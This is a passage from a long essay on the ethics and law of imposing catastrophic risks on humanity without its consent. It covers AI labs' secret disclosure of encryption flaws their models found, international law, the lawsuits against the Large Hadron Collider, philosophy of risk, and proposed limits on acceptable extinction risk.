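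Anthropic does not keep every such finding secret. In July 2026 it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes an attack on a proposed signature scheme and another on a cut-down version of a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. The December findings presumably seemed more dangerous.

But secrecy also puts people at risk. Anyone who has copied encrypted messages can keep them until a way to decrypt them becomes available, so information that people send before they switch encryption methods may stay exposed for good. Two companies also found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that others can do the same, and the companies themselves point out that there are research labs outside the United States. Secrecy is therefore likely to protect people less as time passes.

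Outsiders also have to take the companies' word that there is no immediate threat to the public. The official warnings on 2 December did not help much. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency, in a separate notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The two notices may be consistent if the threat is serious but some way off. A small bank in Peru deciding how much to spend on new systems this year still cannot tell which one to act on.

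The choice of whom to tell was just as important. Researchers who find a flaw in software normally tell the company that makes it and allow time for a fix. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* covers such cases and also allows the company to inform public bodies inside or outside the United States. It does not commit to strict publication timelines. But nobody makes or owns a piece of mathematics, so the companies had no obvious person to tell.

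They chose their own government, and their statement mentions no other. This was a natural choice because the US government can reach many of the organisations that need to act. But the NSA both protects American secrets and intercepts foreign communications, so it could use an unpublished weakness for either purpose. There is no evidence that it has exploited these findings, and it has publicly urged people to abandon the vulnerable cryptography, which would make little sense if it hoped to exploit it. A government in Africa or Asia might still reasonably have wanted to hear about the problem at the same time as the US government.

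The Rupture Brief describes knowledge of these weaknesses becoming the "private holding" of two companies and the officials they consult. Somebody had to decide quickly, and immediate publication would almost certainly have been worse. But Anthropic and OpenAI got to decide because their models had found the weaknesses. They had already made the larger decision to train models that could do this, and no law had required them to ask anyone else.

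### Public agreement, and the claim that people have already given it

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last at least until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who made modern AI possible, along with politicians, clergy and celebrities whose views otherwise differ widely.

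The second condition is unusual because it would let the public refuse a technology that every expert considered safe, whereas most proposals for AI safety would allow a company to go ahead once experts were satisfied. However, the statement does not define "strong public buy-in", which could mean a majority in the United States, a majority in every country, or acceptance by elected governments. Seth Shostak complained that he did not know the decision metric for the proposed worldwide discussion of METI, and the same complaint applies here.

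Polls give some idea of where the public stood in 2025:

| Pollster, date and sample | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025, 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, developers should create superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
| Gallup, April–May 2025, about 3,100 US adults | Whether to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | 80% said yes |
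| Pew Research Center, early 2025, more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries | Whether they trust the EU, the US or China to regulate AI effectively | Medians of 53%, 37% and 27% said they did |

The first poll came from an organisation that wants a ban, and its 64% includes both people who would accept superhuman AI under certain conditions and people who never would. But Gallup, which has no such stake, also found a large majority in favour of caution. The Pew results are awkward for the present arrangement because most of the leading companies, and the government they consulted about the cryptography, are American. These polls are evidence about perceived legitimacy and about how people might vote if asked, but they don't give anybody authority.

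Some defenders of the companies reply that what people do matters more than what they tell pollsters. People use AI products in huge numbers, often every day, and many pay for them, so on this view they have already consented.

Using a chatbot is decent evidence that someone finds it useful, and perhaps that they accept its known faults, but it is very little evidence that they accept the risks of a more powerful model that does not exist yet. They may also use AI because their employer expects it or because their competitors use it. Consent normally requires a way to refuse. David Hume made this point in 1748 against the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He compared them to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. Similarly, a person who never uses AI avoids its errors but is no safer from a pandemic that someone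 else used AI to start. Even if a billion people had consented for themselves, they could not have consented for the other seven billion.

Other critics doubt that AI is likely to kill everyone and worry more about who will control it. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and that people will have time to adapt. They warn that restricting powerful AI to a few trusted hands would concentrate power and leave society more fragile. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry, is mainly concerned with the power large technology companies already have over workers and public life.

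If these critics are right, strict licensing could make things worse, because the largest companies would find it easiest to meet the conditions. Their argument is weaker against a ban that applies to everyone, because no company would get a licence, but a ban would still give a good deal of power to whoever enforced it. People who expect a catastrophe and people who expect a monopoly both object that a few companies are making decisions for everybody else.

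## What does existing law say about endangering everyone?

International law has no general ban on endangering humanity, and no international body has a general power to license or stop activities that might do so. States have mostly accepted narrower duties, such as taking care and warning each other.

### Freedom as the default

In the 1927 *Lotus* case, a dispute between France and Turkey over a collision at sea, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed. The usual reading is that a state may do anything it has not agreed to avoid, either by treaty or through custom. Custom here means what states generally do because they believe the law requires it.

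Apart from a few crimes such as genocide, international law binds states, not private persons. Companies and scientists must follow the law of the country they work in. If that country has no law against sending messages to other stars or releasing particles from a balloon, they may legally do so, no matter how many people in other countries object.

### The duty not to harm other countries

The main limit on this freedom comes from a dispute about a smelter at Trail in British Columbia, whose fumes drifted across the border and damaged land in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes fumes to damage another state's territory, if the consequences are serious and the evidence of damage is "clear and convincing". It held Canada responsible even though a private company owned the smelter, and allowed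 the smelter to keep operating under a system of controls.

The fumes had been doing visible damage for years. A catastrophe that has never happened leaves no such evidence, so later lawyers focused on risk. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, adopted articles on preventing cross-border harm from lawful activities. The articles apply even when harm is unlikely, if it would be disastrous.

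The *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Centre for International Law, 2001) oblige a government to require prior authorisation for a risky activity and to base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. It must warn the states likely to be affected, share the technical information, and wait up to six months for their reply before deciding. If any of them asks for consultations, it must take part in good faith. It must also inform the people at risk and "ascertain their views". But it may withhold industrial secrets and information vital to national security, which could cover much of what outsiders would want to know about a cooling particle or an AI model.

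The articles do not require the other states' consent. If consultations fail, the government may go ahead, provided it takes their interests into account. The International Law Commission denied those states a veto because the activities are usually important to the country that hosts them and a neighbour acting in bad faith could block any agreement. This seems a fair compromise for a chemical plant near a border, but it is much less fair when the harm would be irreversible. The commission observed that compensation often cannot restore what people had before an accident.

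Governments have been slow to commit even to this. Fourteen years after the commission finished its work, its page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* still listed no treaty based on the articles. But the underlying duty binds states as customary law. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, confirmed in an advisory opinion on climate change that the duty covers global harm as well as pollution that crosses one border. States must also regulate private operators, and they may not ignore plausible signs of danger just because the science is uncertain. The court also expects "prudence and caution" from states when a technology for reducing one risk creates others, a standard that would presumably apply to solar geoengineering.

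According to *A landmark climate verdict*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, states owe these duties to the international community as a whole. That should make it easier for a country to complain on everyone's behalf. But these are duties of diligence, so a government that assessed the danger properly, consulted widely and regulated well would not have broken them merely because the catastrophe happened.

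The commission's articles also apply only to harm that arises through an activity's "physical consequences", and not through somebody's later decision. In the commission's example, a stockpile of weapons counts as a risk because it might explode, but not because a government might use it in a war. A leak from a laboratory and a cooled stratosphere are clearly covered. A published method for altering a virus and published model weights in the hands of a criminal probably aren't, since the harm depends on somebody choosing to use them. An interstellar message may not be covered either, because any attack would be the aliens' decision.

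### Who can say no under the treaties?

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state responsible for what its citizens and companies do in space, and requires it to authorise and supervise their activities. A state that expects its plans to interfere harmfully with another's space activities must consult first, but the other state cannot veto the plans. It is doubtful whether the treaty applies to somebody who transmits from the ground, since only the signal goes into space. If it does, the sender's own government decides whether to allow the transmission, even though the treaty calls the exploration of space "the province of all mankind".

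In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a decision that people often call a moratorium on geoengineering. It invites governments to ensure that no climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it, with an exception for small, controlled studies. The decision doesn't prohibit geoengineering or give anyone the power to stop it, and the United States has never joined the convention. It does make it hard to claim that the world has tacitly agreed to geoengineering.

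An amendment to the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping at sea, would come much closer to requiring a real licence. The parties adopted it in 2013, a year after the ocean fertilisation experiment off Haida Gwaii. It would ban ocean fertilisation except for genuine research, and a national authority would have to assess each experiment and could refuse a permit. But two thirds of the parties must accept the amendment before it takes effect, and only a handful did so in its first decade. It also covers only what people put into the sea, so it would not govern particles in the stratosphere.

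The 1976 convention on environmental modification bans hostile uses that have widespread, long-lasting or severe effects on another party, and expressly leaves peaceful uses alone. A state that caused a drought by altering the climate would violate the convention if it meant to ruin an enemy's harvest, but not if it was trying to save its own crops. A party that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China, the two countries best able to cool the planet over others' objections, each have a veto.

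The Biological Weapons Convention, which also exempts peaceful work, requires each party to ban biological weapons on its own territory. But it has no inspectors, and complaints again go to the Security Council. National rules, such as the American conditions on research funding, govern peaceful experiments. None of these five treaties deals with training or releasing an AI model.

### The lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider

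People have sometimes asked judges to stop a danger that no treaty covered. In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes subatomic particles together. They feared that it would create a small black hole, or an exotic particle that would set off a runaway reaction and convert the Earth into a different form of matter. The collider belongs to CERN, a European intergovernmental organisation, but the United States had helped pay for it, so Sancho and Wagner argued that American agencies should have prepared an environmental impact statement first.

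In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the federal district court in Hawaii dismissed the case without deciding whether the Large Hadron Collider was safe. American law requires an environmental impact statement only for "major Federal actions". The United States had contributed $531 million, less than 10% of the construction cost, and had no vote on CERN's council, so the court found that the American role was not a major federal action and that the court had no jurisdiction. Judge Helen Gillmor acknowledged that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists" but thought it belonged in the political process, although by her own findings American politicians had no say in how CERN ran the collider.

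The appeal failed in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) because Wagner had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case. The judges required a credible threat of harm and held that a "speculative fear" was not enough. They added that winning would not have helped him, because CERN was not a party to the case and would have carried on.

According to a law review article by Tan, the government had also argued that Sancho's injury was not personal, because the collider would have to destroy the whole world to affect him. Neither court adopted this argument, which is fortunate because it would mean that nobody could sue over a danger that threatened everybody.

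German judges came slightly closer to assessing the risk. A German woman claimed that her government had to protect her from the collider, and lost in the lower courts. In February 2010 the Constitutional Court rejected her complaint as inadmissible because she had not substantiated it (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010). The news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) quotes the court as saying that she could not give "a coherent account of how her fears would come about". The court also noted that scientists overwhelmingly considered the experiments safe. Courts need some test like this, because otherwise anyone could halt any research by describing a large enough disaster.

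Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* describes a later ruling in North Rhine-Westphalia that did address the risk itself. The court concluded that a hazard was impossible according to the science of the time, but it relied on safety reports from CERN, which ran the machine.

The physicists were almost certainly right, because cosmic rays have caused more energetic collisions on the Earth and other bodies for billions of years without destroying them. But courts would find it just as hard to judge a better-founded fear. Arvidsson (2023), in *Safeguarding the Far Future*, points out that only a small community may understand the science, which leaves judges dependent on the people they are supposed to control.

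Arvidsson suggests that reviewers should examine how reliable a safety assessment is, instead of choosing between scientific theories or estimating the probability of disaster. They would ask who made the assessment, whether those people were biased, and whether they relied on flawed or incomplete information. This seems more realistic, because a judge who can't work out how well an altered flu virus would spread can still notice that the lowest estimate of the danger came from the head of the laboratory that made the virus.

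### The Nuclear Tests cases

In 1973, Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. The fallout was measurable, but the danger was far smaller than a threat to all of humanity. In June the court ordered France, by eight votes to six, to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australian territory while the case continued, and made a similar order for New Zealand. France denied that the court had jurisdiction, stayed away from the hearings and kept testing.

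In 1974 French leaders announced publicly that France would end its atmospheric nuclear tests that year. The International Court of Justice held that these statements legally bound France and, by nine votes to six, that there was nothing left to decide. It never ruled on whether the tests had been lawful. Australia and New Zealand, which had sued to stop the tests, got most of what they wanted because France chose to promise it. When France resumed underground tests in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen its case, but the court refused because the original case had been about atmospheric tests.

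The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction in some form. France withdrew its general acceptance in 1974, and the United States, China and Russia have none in force. The court can also advise the UN without any state's consent, but in 1996 it could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake.

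### A crime of postericide

In *Endangering Humanity*, the philosopher McKinnon (2017) proposes a new international crime of "postericide", defined as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". Near extinction means that a process is under way that would wipe out the species if it continued. Starting such a process or making an existing one worse would be a crime.

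In one of McKinnon's examples, a fossil fuel company quietly develops solar geoengineering, and governments later pay it to cool a planet that has warmed by 4°C. The company collapses in a financial crash, the cooling stops abruptly, and warming jumps to 7°C or more. Each government had good reasons to hire the company, so it could be hard to say who committed the crime.

McKinnon bases the proposal on the harm to people who would live through the approach to extinction, rather than on the badness of extinction itself, which philosophers explain in very different ways. The people living through that period would lose their security, and with it the enjoyment of all their other rights. International criminal law already exists partly to protect basic rights from widespread attack. McKinnon takes another view from the legal philosopher Antony Duff, that criminal trials call people to account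 before their political community. On this view, the community for this crime would be humanity, including people not yet born.

Unlike existing international crimes, the proposed crime of postericide would allow prosecutors to charge people for creating a danger even if no harm followed, as they do with drunk drivers, and would require only recklessness. Both changes make sense because nobody would be left to hold a trial after human extinction.

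The comparison with drunk driving also shows how hard postericide would be to prove. Legislators can set an alcohol limit because they know how often drivers at each level kill people, but there are no such statistics for extinction. McKinnon answers that we can often tell that an action makes an outcome more likely without knowing by how much. McKinnon follows the philosopher Henry Shue in thinking that we may disregard the exact probability if the possible loss is huge, we understand how it would come about, the conditions for it are building up, and prevention would not cost too much. Extreme climate change may pass that test, but a message to the stars would not, because nobody knows how it would lead to disaster. Researchers still disagree about whether advanced AI would lead to disaster.

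Deterrence is also uncertain. McKinnon concedes that the rich and powerful people most likely to be prosecuted might hide what they were doing, which could make the danger worse, and that the new crime might weaken an already fragile legal system. The United States, China and Russia have not joined the International Criminal Court, so their leaders would have little to fear from it. Executives with lawyers and insurers might well be more careful. But recklessness, as McKinnon defines it, requires people to know that they are imposing an unacceptable danger, so someone like Zaitsev, who believed that sending messages to other stars was safe, would not be guilty.

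## Can a risk to everyone be justified without everyone's consent?

McKinnon's proposed crime would punish people who knowingly expose humanity to an unacceptable danger, so judges would have to decide which dangers are acceptable. Philosophers find this hard to decide even for ordinary risks. Nobody could drive a car if every risk to others required their consent, but if consent didn't matter, anyone would be allowed to risk eight billion lives when they expected enough good to come of it.

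### Nozick's problem

*Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974) raised a difficulty for the view, which Nozick held, that everyone has rights others may not infringe without permission. Killing someone violates their rights, but it is unclear how small the risk of killing them must be before imposing it is no longer a violation. One could set a limit on expected harm, the probability of the harm multiplied by its severity. But in the tradition Nozick was defending, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, and limiting expected harm to the equivalent of a penny would forbid much of ordinary life.

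Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, suggests judging a risk by how abnormal the harm would be, as well as how probable. When a careful driver kills somebody, the death usually needs an explanation, such as a failed brake. If someone plays Russian roulette on a stranger with a million-chamber gun, a death needs no such explanation. This fits most people's sense that careful driving is allowed and the roulette is not. But a disaster at a well-run laboratory would also need explaining, so the idea gives little protection against rare accidents with enormous consequences.

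Nozick also considered letting people take risks if they paid for them. They could pay whoever was harmed, but after a planetary catastrophe there might be nobody left to pay or be paid. They could instead pay everyone they exposed to the risk. American officials value avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of death at very roughly $10, so exposing all of humanity to a 1 in 10,000 chance would cost about $1,000 per person, or $8 trillion in total. Nobody has offered to pay this, and many people would refuse the money.

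Asking everyone is no more practical. At one person a second, asking eight billion people would take about 250 years, and many of them are too young to understand the question. If only one in a million said no, there would still be 8,000 vetoes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk points out that even in a single town, giving every resident a veto over every driver would create "a society of stalemates". Those vetoes would also harm people, such as patients whom no ambulance could reach.

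### Consent that nobody has actually given

Some argue that people consent tacitly, through what they do. John Locke thought that anyone who travels on a country's roads tacitly accepts its laws. This argument works fairly well for traffic risks, because most people know that roads are dangerous, use them anyway, and can reduce their own exposure. It doesn't work well for risks to the whole planet, because nobody can leave. David Hume compared tacit consent to saying that a man carried onto a ship asleep accepts the captain's authority by staying aboard, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. The people of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean, who drive off visitors with arrows, have withdrawn from world society about as completely as anyone can, but they would still be affected if someone cooled the planet by putting reflective particles in the stratosphere.

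Another possible justification is hypothetical consent, the agreement people would give under stated conditions. John Rawls and John Harsanyi both imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing what position they would hold in it. Harsanyi's choosers assume they are equally likely to be anyone, so they pick the rules with the best average result. Rawls's choosers know nothing about the probabilities, so they pick the rules that make the worst position as good as possible.

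Suppose a project would make everyone much richer but has a small chance of killing everyone. Harsanyi's choosers would accept it if the gain were large enough. If Rawls's choosers applied their rule to the project, they would refuse it however large the gain, because the worst result is that everybody dies. So whether humanity "would agree" depends on the conditions a philosopher sets for the thought experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on whether such thought experiments help with real risks, because we are uncertain about what will happen, not about who we are. This objection seems especially strong for extinction, where everyone ends up in the same position. The thought experiment may still help people judge whether the benefits are fairly shared.

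Even if every reasonable person would agree to a risk, that is not the same as their permission. Surgeons rely on hypothetical consent when a patient is unconscious and can't be asked, but they may not operate on a patient who is awake and refuses, however foolish the refusal. Most people could answer if asked about a risk to humanity, and those planning a project that creates one usually have time to ask at least some of them.

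### A fair exchange of risks

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk and looks for fair exceptions. He holds that imposing a risk on someone is acceptable if it belongs to an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, I may drive near you, and in return you may drive near me. Charles Fried had earlier proposed a similar pool of "normal" risks. Nozick objected that a child who dies from such a risk never benefits from imposing risks on others, but he thought the pool might be the best practical arrangement.

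Hansson's account explains why driving is allowed without letting anyone risk everything. Tacit and hypothetical consent cannot do both. His account also rules out most planetary risks as people now impose them. A farmer in Niger, for example, cannot release a frontier AI model or an altered flu virus, so the farmer gets no matching freedom in return for bearing these risks.

Giving everyone that freedom would be disastrous. Suppose each of the UN's 193 member states ran one project a year with a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity. If the risks were independent, humanity would have about a 62% chance of going extinct within 50 years. Drivers can exchange risks because society survives road deaths, but a fair exchange of extinction risks could not last long.

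Hansson also allows people to exchange one kind of risk for a different kind of benefit. An AI company could therefore argue that the farmer will get cheap medical advice or better seeds. This is a decent argument if the benefits arrive, but somebody has to make sure they do, because a company's hope that its product will eventually help everyone is not yet an equitable system.

### One shared risk or eight billion separate ones

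Contractualists, such as T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. They compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. Some judge a complaint by the person's prospects before the act, and others by what actually happens to that person.

A hypothetical vaccine spares each of a million children a week-long fever but kills one of them. Before anyone knows which child will die, the vaccine is a reasonable risk for each child. Afterwards, the dead child's parents have a far stronger complaint than any family would have had about a fever. If we judge the vaccine by how each person ends up, it is wrong, and so is much road building. That is one reason to judge risks by each person's prospects beforehand instead.

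Now suppose that an experiment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people at once and otherwise harms nobody. The expected number of deaths is 800,000. Yet each person's chance of dying is lower than the average person's chance of dying on the roads in a single year, which is about 1 in 7,000. Compare a food additive that gives each of the eight billion people a separate 1 in 10,000 chance of death:

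| | Experiment (one shared risk) | Additive (separate risks) |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of dying | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected deaths | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Most likely result | Nobody dies | About 800,000 people die |
| Chance that at least one person dies | 1 in 10,000 | Practically certain |
| Chance that everyone dies | 1 in 10,000 | Practically zero |

With the additive, the death toll would almost certainly fall between 797,000 and 803,000. Most people would probably be horrified by both, but many would think the experiment worse, and it is hard to say why.

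Expected deaths do not explain why the experiment seems worse than the additive, since the number is the same for both. Contractualists who judge by prospects cannot easily explain it either, because each person faces the same chance of death in both cases. Contractualists who judge by outcomes should think the additive is worse, because it is almost certain to give hundreds of thousands of people the strongest possible complaint, while the experiment will probably give nobody a complaint. Concern for equality also counts against the additive, which kills some people and spares others, while the experiment gives everyone the same fate.

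Kent (2003), a Cambridge physicist, offers a principle that does favour the common reaction in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. He assumes that a thousand deaths in one disaster are at least a thousand times as bad for society as one death. Anyone who thinks they are more than a thousand times as bad should prefer the additive. But the principle needs a justification, because the thousandth person to die loses as much as the first.

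There are two good reasons to treat extinction differently. First, the world would survive the additive, with its children, languages and unfinished work, since about 800,000 people die every five days anyway. If the experiment went wrong, nothing would carry on, and there would be no future generations. Second, people alive now have a personal stake in what survives them, since dying while your children live is a very different loss from dying along with them. A contractualist who looks at prospects can count this stake if "prospects" includes what happens to the things a person cares about.

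The other reason is that people could respond to the additive. Doctors would notice the deaths, governments could withdraw the product, and courts could make the manufacturer pay the families. Nobody could do any of this after the experiment. For Hansson, though, both projects would be wrong if one company imposed them and gave little in return. It would be odd to say that the deaths of the additive's victims mattered less because other people had survived.

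### What medical research can lend

Medical researchers must normally get informed consent before they expose anyone to an experiment. Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer, in *Political Legitimacy in Decisions about Experiments in Solar Radiation Management*, apply this rule to climate experiments. They say researchers should obtain the global public's consent, "in some appropriate form", before an experiment begins. Under their framework, researchers should also protect basic rights, keep the risks low relative to the benefits, distribute both fairly, and make the experiment no longer, wider or stronger than necessary. The framework covers only experiments large enough to alter the climate of a region or the globe, so it would not have applied to SCoPEx.

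Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer concede that the analogy with medicine is imperfect, because one patient can join a drug trial while another declines, but nobody can take part in a large climate experiment unless everybody does. They compare such an experiment to compulsory vaccination or adding fluoride to drinking water, which governments can impose without unanimous agreement. They conclude that political legitimacy should replace individual consent. An international institution could approve an experiment if the institution had the continuing support of democratic states and at least the larger undemocratic ones, respected human rights, did more good than the feasible alternatives, and was open enough for the public to monitor and punish it. They do not claim that the institution could also approve deployment.

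This gives up more of the medical model than Morrow and colleagues acknowledge. In medicine, an ethics committee's approval comes on top of the patient's consent, and the patient can still refuse or withdraw. In the climate version, approval replaces consent and nobody can withdraw. The comparison with fluoride also depends on a government that already has authority over the people who drink the water, and no institution has such authority over the world's climate. Their conditions may be good ones for a global institution, but a body that met them would still be governing people without having obtained their consent.

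Lipsitch and Galvani used the Nuremberg Code to argue against experiments with pandemic pathogens. American judges set out the Code in 1947, at the end of a trial of Nazi doctors. Its first requirement is voluntary consent, which flu researchers could never get from everyone an escaped virus might infect. Under the Code, an experiment should also promise valuable results that researchers cannot get by other methods, and its risks should not exceed the importance of the problem. Lipsitch and Galvani thought the pathogen experiments failed this test because safer methods were available.

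The judges wrote these rules to protect the subjects of experiments, but it seems reasonable to extend them to a passer-by who catches an escaped virus, because bystanders deserve at least as much protection as volunteers. A more serious limit is that the rules can show that an experiment is wrong, but not who may approve one that passes. Somebody also has to judge whether the safer methods are good enough, and Fouchier and Lipsitch, who disagreed about the odds of an escape, would not have agreed on that either.

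### Häggström's taxi

The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, begins with a family in a taxi approaching a bridge that has started to lift. The driver asks whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was then about to release OpenAI's GPT-5, and sees three differences. Nobody could reliably estimate the danger from GPT-5, the stakes were far larger, and Altman, unlike the driver, did not ask the people who would bear the risk.

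Häggström thinks that all three differences make Altman's duty of restraint stronger. He is clearly right about asking. But the stakes are larger on both sides, since a useful AI model may do much more good than saving five minutes, as he also says. The taxi case is easy partly because there is so little to gain.

A harder case is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a small chance of extinction could be worth taking if advanced AI helped people escape ageing and death, according to AI Directory's *Nick Bostrom*, a summary of the paper. The argument is serious when judged by each person's own prospects, but those prospects differ greatly. Somebody aged 85 might sensibly accept a 5% chance of dying this year in return for a fair chance of decades more life. A healthy ten-year-old has much more to lose and much more time to wait for a safer version, yet one AI programme would impose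 the same gamble on both.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that each of us has a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of human extinction we would accept in return for the benefits of AI. Aaronson's own is 2%, partly because AI might save us from other dangers. Häggström gives no such figure, but puts the present risk in double-digit percentages and considers it far too high. Häggström wants to require developers to show that the risk is small before they release a model, and argues that their safety tests cannot show this.

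The Faust parameter is a good way to get people to state their views, but it cannot settle what a company may do, because a person who would accept a 2% risk and a person who would accept one in a billion are subject to the same decision. Setting the limit at the most cautious person's number would again give everyone a veto, while setting it at the company's number would make everyone else's irrelevant.

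Applying the limit to each release separately would also be a mistake. If every new model carried a 2% chance of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Surviving the first 30 would not be very reassuring, because the chance of doing so would be 55% even at that level of risk. Nozick noticed a similar problem with small risks that are harmless individually but not together. Somebody has to decide which of them to allow, and without a government nobody is entitled to. Companies that each judge only their own models have the same problem.

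Häggström agrees with Hansson that informed consent does not extend to whole societies. Giving everyone a veto would stop large projects, and calling it informed consent is misleading if people cannot opt out. Häggström asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. Such elections would be much better than a company deciding privately. But Americans are only about 4% of humanity, so an American election could not give consent for everyone else. Häggström therefore wants American regulation first and binding international agreements soon afterwards.

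### What chance of destroying the world is small enough?

People often cite the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, as a case in which someone set a limit on acceptable risk. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic explosion might set off a nuclear reaction in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck about Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly less.

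The story is doubtful. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* points out that many of Buck's quotations from Compton repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place. The number has also changed in retelling. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million, a ninth of the original figure.

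Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that igniting the atmosphere was "simply impossible". Soon after the war, Bethe had told a Senate committee only that it seemed "extremely unlikely", Time reported. Kent thinks Compton probably did give Buck the figure, because Compton never corrected the article. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

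The technical report on the question that called further work "highly desirable" in its conclusion is dated August 1946, a year after the test. Häggström quotes it and says that the test went ahead despite this doubt. The physicists may well have had similar doubts earlier, but Bethe had found the reaction incredibly unlikely in 1942, and the leading theorists seem to have gone ahead because they thought it could not happen. That is a much better reason than accepting a three-in-a-million risk, but they still reached this conclusion in secret, on behalf of about 2.3 billion people.

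Physicists made a similar judgement more openly in 1999, before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State started a new particle collider. The worry was that it might create a "killer strangelet", an exotic particle of the kind that later featured in the lawsuits over the Large Hadron Collider. Two groups of physicists gave theoretical reasons why this could not happen. They also calculated upper limits on the risk, based on the fact that cosmic rays had not already destroyed the Moon or too many stars. One group put the limit at 1 in 50 million over the collider's ten years. The other gave several limits, and at first said that even a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

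Kent multiplied these limits by the six billion people then alive. Even 1 in 50 million allows for up to 120 expected deaths, and no government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. A limit of 1 in 10,000 allows for 600,000. These figures were upper limits on the risk rather than estimates of it, and Kent accepts that the true risk may well have been zero. But if the physicists wanted the limits alone to reassure people, they needed lower ones. The second group withdrew its reassuring remarks after Kent objected.

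Kent then worked out a stricter standard from British rules on nuclear waste. Under those rules, the chance of an accident that would kill about five people should be no more than one in a million per year. Being at least as cautious about an accident that would kill everyone gives a limit of about one in a thousand trillion per year. Kent gets a limit ten million times lower by also counting future generations.

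Others compared the collider's risk with natural dangers. The chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity in a given year is perhaps one in a billion, and some people involved in the decision considered accepting any man-made risk below that. Kent replies that we do not let a factory kill people merely because many more die of natural causes. That seems right, at least where the factory's victims had no say and get little in return.

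The proposed limits are extraordinarily far apart:

| Limit | Chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson, for AI | 2% | 160 million |
| Compton, according to Buck | 3 in a million | 24,000 |
| Asteroid comparison | 1 in a billion per year | 8 a year |
| Kent, without future generations | 1 in a thousand trillion per year | 1 every 125,000 years |

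The risk limits differ partly because they allow for very different benefits. Aaronson was thinking of a technology that might save humanity, and Compton of a war against Hitler, while the collider offered mainly knowledge. Kent admits that leaving out the benefits may make the strictest limit too strict.

Kent's limit is also hard to apply in practice. Scientists make mistakes, and Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000) argues that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarmingly high when the possible result is a global catastrophe. Hardly any argument about a new technology is reliable enough to show that a risk is below one in a thousand trillion, so officials who applied the limit literally would have to forbid almost anything for which somebody could describe a route to disaster. A numerical limit also can't settle whether to send messages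 to other stars, because nobody can estimate the danger.

Kent's more useful proposal is that governments should agree on acceptable risk limits before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and that the people who assess the risk should include experts with no stake in the experiment. At Brookhaven, the physicists and administrators who wanted to use the collider had largely chosen the standard themselves.

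## Who is entitled to a say?

Kent wanted governments to agree in advance on limits for catastrophic risk, and Häggström wanted well-informed voters to decide about AI. Both proposals depend on which governments or voters count. A vote cannot settle that, because somebody would first have to decide who could vote.

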